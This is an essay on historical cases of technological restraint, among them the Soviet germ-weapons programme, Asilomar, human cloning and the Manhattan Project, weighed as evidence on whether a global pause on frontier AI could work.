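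The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank that opposes AI treaties, argues that China would sign one intending to cheat. It says American courts would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. The institute compares this to Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's under nuclear agreements, but the Soviet biological weapons programme is probably a better example than either.

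The Soviet germ-weapons programme shows that a great power can hide a large illegal programme for more than 15 years when nobody has the right to inspect it. It is weaker evidence about a treaty with inspectors, which most advocates of an AI pause propose. Germ-weapons laboratories are also easier to hide because they can pass for vaccine plants, whereas a frontier training run still needs a very large data centre. But governments often resist inspections. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add them to the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that they would miss cheats and expose American secrets.

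### Scientists who stopped themselves

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. These included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and inserting genes from tumour viruses. The scientists feared that the altered microbes might escape and spread disease.

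The scientists who called for the moratorium had no legal power to enforce it. A researcher who ignored them might have made a discovery first, but would have risked angering the colleagues who reviewed papers and grant applications. There is no known violation. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with rules that required stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines the next year and soon began to relax them, because the feared accidents did not happen. This is a counterexample to the worry that a pause would never end.

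Compliance with recombinant DNA rules weakened once a valuable product was in sight. In 1977, a University of California team competing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified. In a 2008 article in *Nature*, Paul Berg urged scientists at publicly funded institutions to agree on rules for new technologies early, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated the field. Companies already dominate frontier AI development, so by that standard it is already late to agree on rules.

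### Human cloning

After Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, some people expected human clones to follow soon. Karpf recalls in *The myth of technological inevitability* that *WIRED* magazine routinely presented human cloning as the future between 1997 and 2002. Nathan Myhrvold, then Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote in the magazine that "Fear of clones is just another form of racism."

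Nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. Many countries ban reproductive cloning, but the United States has no federal ban and the UN's 2005 declaration against it is not binding. There has been little temptation to try, because cloning is dangerous and offers most parents little that fertility treatment does not. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, they implanted 79 embryos to get two healthy babies. Cloning is a poor guide to AI because there is so little to gain from it, as Barnett and colleagues argue.

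Gene editing shows how easily one person can break a taboo. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of human embryos that became twin girls. China imprisoned him, and no embryo-editing industry followed. His breach did little harm to the wider restraint, but a single breach that produced a dangerous AI system might be enough to cause the harm a pause is meant to prevent.

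### Racing a rival that had fallen behind

The physicists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one first. Their fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938. One of the physicists, Leo Szilard, also campaigned to keep research from helping Germany. According to Grace, scientists withheld their results but recorded who had found them first, so that nobody lost credit. Voluntary limits on publication largely worked within a small field and against a common enemy.

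Early in 1942 the German army concluded that an atomic bomb would come too late to affect the war, and it gave up control of the research. That summer the United States set up the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion. German scientists never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. In November 1944 American investigators captured papers in Strasbourg showing how far behind Germany was.

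Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Manhattan Project's Los Alamos laboratory, had joined so that the Allies could deter Hitler from using a bomb. In his 1985 essay "Leaving the bomb project", he recalled asking to go home when he learned late in 1944 that Germany had abandoned its effort. He is usually described as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience. He wrote that most colleagues who discussed it with him stayed because they wanted to see whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some agreed with him but feared for their careers.

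Rotblat was writing 40 years later, and nobody in 1942 could safely assume that Germany would fail to build a bomb. The Manhattan Project is therefore better evidence about when to stop than about whether to start. Its original justification had largely disappeared by the end of 1944, but work continued because the project had by then acquired money, momentum and other purposes.

The Manhattan Project also helped the Soviet Union get the bomb. Soviet spies obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb, Stalin gave his own programme the highest priority after Hiroshima, and the first Soviet bomb, in 1949, was nearly a copy. Anyone who cites the Manhattan Project as a reason to outrun China should also consider how quickly a rival can copy the winner. A defender of racing can reply that the Soviet Union would have built a bomb eventually and that America was safer for having one first.

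### The technologies nobody remembers

The AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of technological delay, restraint or abandonment, though he says many need more study. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) includes Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, which was never built. It also includes nuclear-powered aircraft, the "death dust" that three countries considered as a radiological weapon, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. In the early 1990s, the American defence research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think".

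Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is, because they remember dangerous weapons and broken treaties but rarely hear about technologies that nobody built. When a government gives up a project because of its risks, people may later assume that the project could never have worked. CSIS describes a similar problem with inspections, since a country that decides not to start a secret programme for fear of discovery leaves no evidence for historians to find.

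His own list could mislead in the other direction. He attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to the more masculine image of petrol cars, but early electric cars also had poor batteries. Grace's examples include both neglect and deliberate restraint. Researchers neglected Alexander Fleming's 1928 observation that a mould affected bacteria. Nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial infections were killing some 300,000 Americans a year. The US ban on human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s was deliberate, and it lasted despite strep A killing 500,000 people a year worldwide.

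Even a perfect list of successes would not show how often attempts at restraint succeed. Maas's 160 cases, if all are real, could come from 200 attempts, a success rate of 80%, or from 16,000, a rate of 1%. Nobody has a full count of attempts, and most would differ greatly from AI anyway. The cases refute the claim that people always build what they can, and they show that restraint can last for decades, but they do not show how likely restraint is for AI. *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*, another version of Maas's essay, adds that his analysis does not show that restraint on AI would be easy or wise.

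### How AI differs

AI's commercial value is the most obvious reason to expect restraint to be harder. *Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen* notes that companies did not sell nuclear weapons for profit during the Cold War, whereas a treaty on AI would restrict a technology useful for programming, drug discovery and much else. Maas finds that countries and companies have more often held back on their own when a technology had an uncertain payoff, no profitable uses along the way and a single institution in charge. Frontier AI already earns money at every stage, and several private companies are developing it.

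Countries can agree to give up a profitable technology. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk in favour of a treaty, cites the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out the profitable chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Scientists could detect cheating by measuring the atmosphere, and after they traced new emissions to eastern China in 2019, the emissions fell. But manufacturers could sell substitutes for those chemicals, whereas existing AI models can substitute for more advanced ones only for people who don't need the new abilities.

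Software is also much easier to copy than a bomb. The encryption controls failed for this reason, and a leaked model could spread in the same way. The Free Beacon reports that Chinese hackers have already targeted Taiwanese government websites with an automated hacking program built on a freely downloadable model. A pause would come too late to stop that capability from spreading, but it could still stop developers from training stronger models.

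The dangers of AI are harder to demonstrate than those of a nuclear explosion, and an agreement would have to come before the worst of them appeared. The nuclear treaty took effect 25 years after Hiroshima. But biologists paused some of their experiments in 1974 before anyone had been hurt, so people do not always need a disaster to persuade them. It helped that the biologists were giving up only a few experiments for a few months.

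Two features of AI make restraint easier. First, the supply of advanced chips depends on a handful of companies, which gives governments something physical to control, as uranium does for nuclear inspectors. Second, dangerous AI also endangers the people who build it. Grace argues that if a type of AI would probably destroy its creators, people have no more economic incentive to build it than to build a useless machine. They might still build it by mistake, or because they disagreed about the risk. Even people who know the risk may go ahead, as the Soviet Union did when it continued its germ weapons programme for more than a decade after the leak at Sverdlovsk had killed its own citizens.
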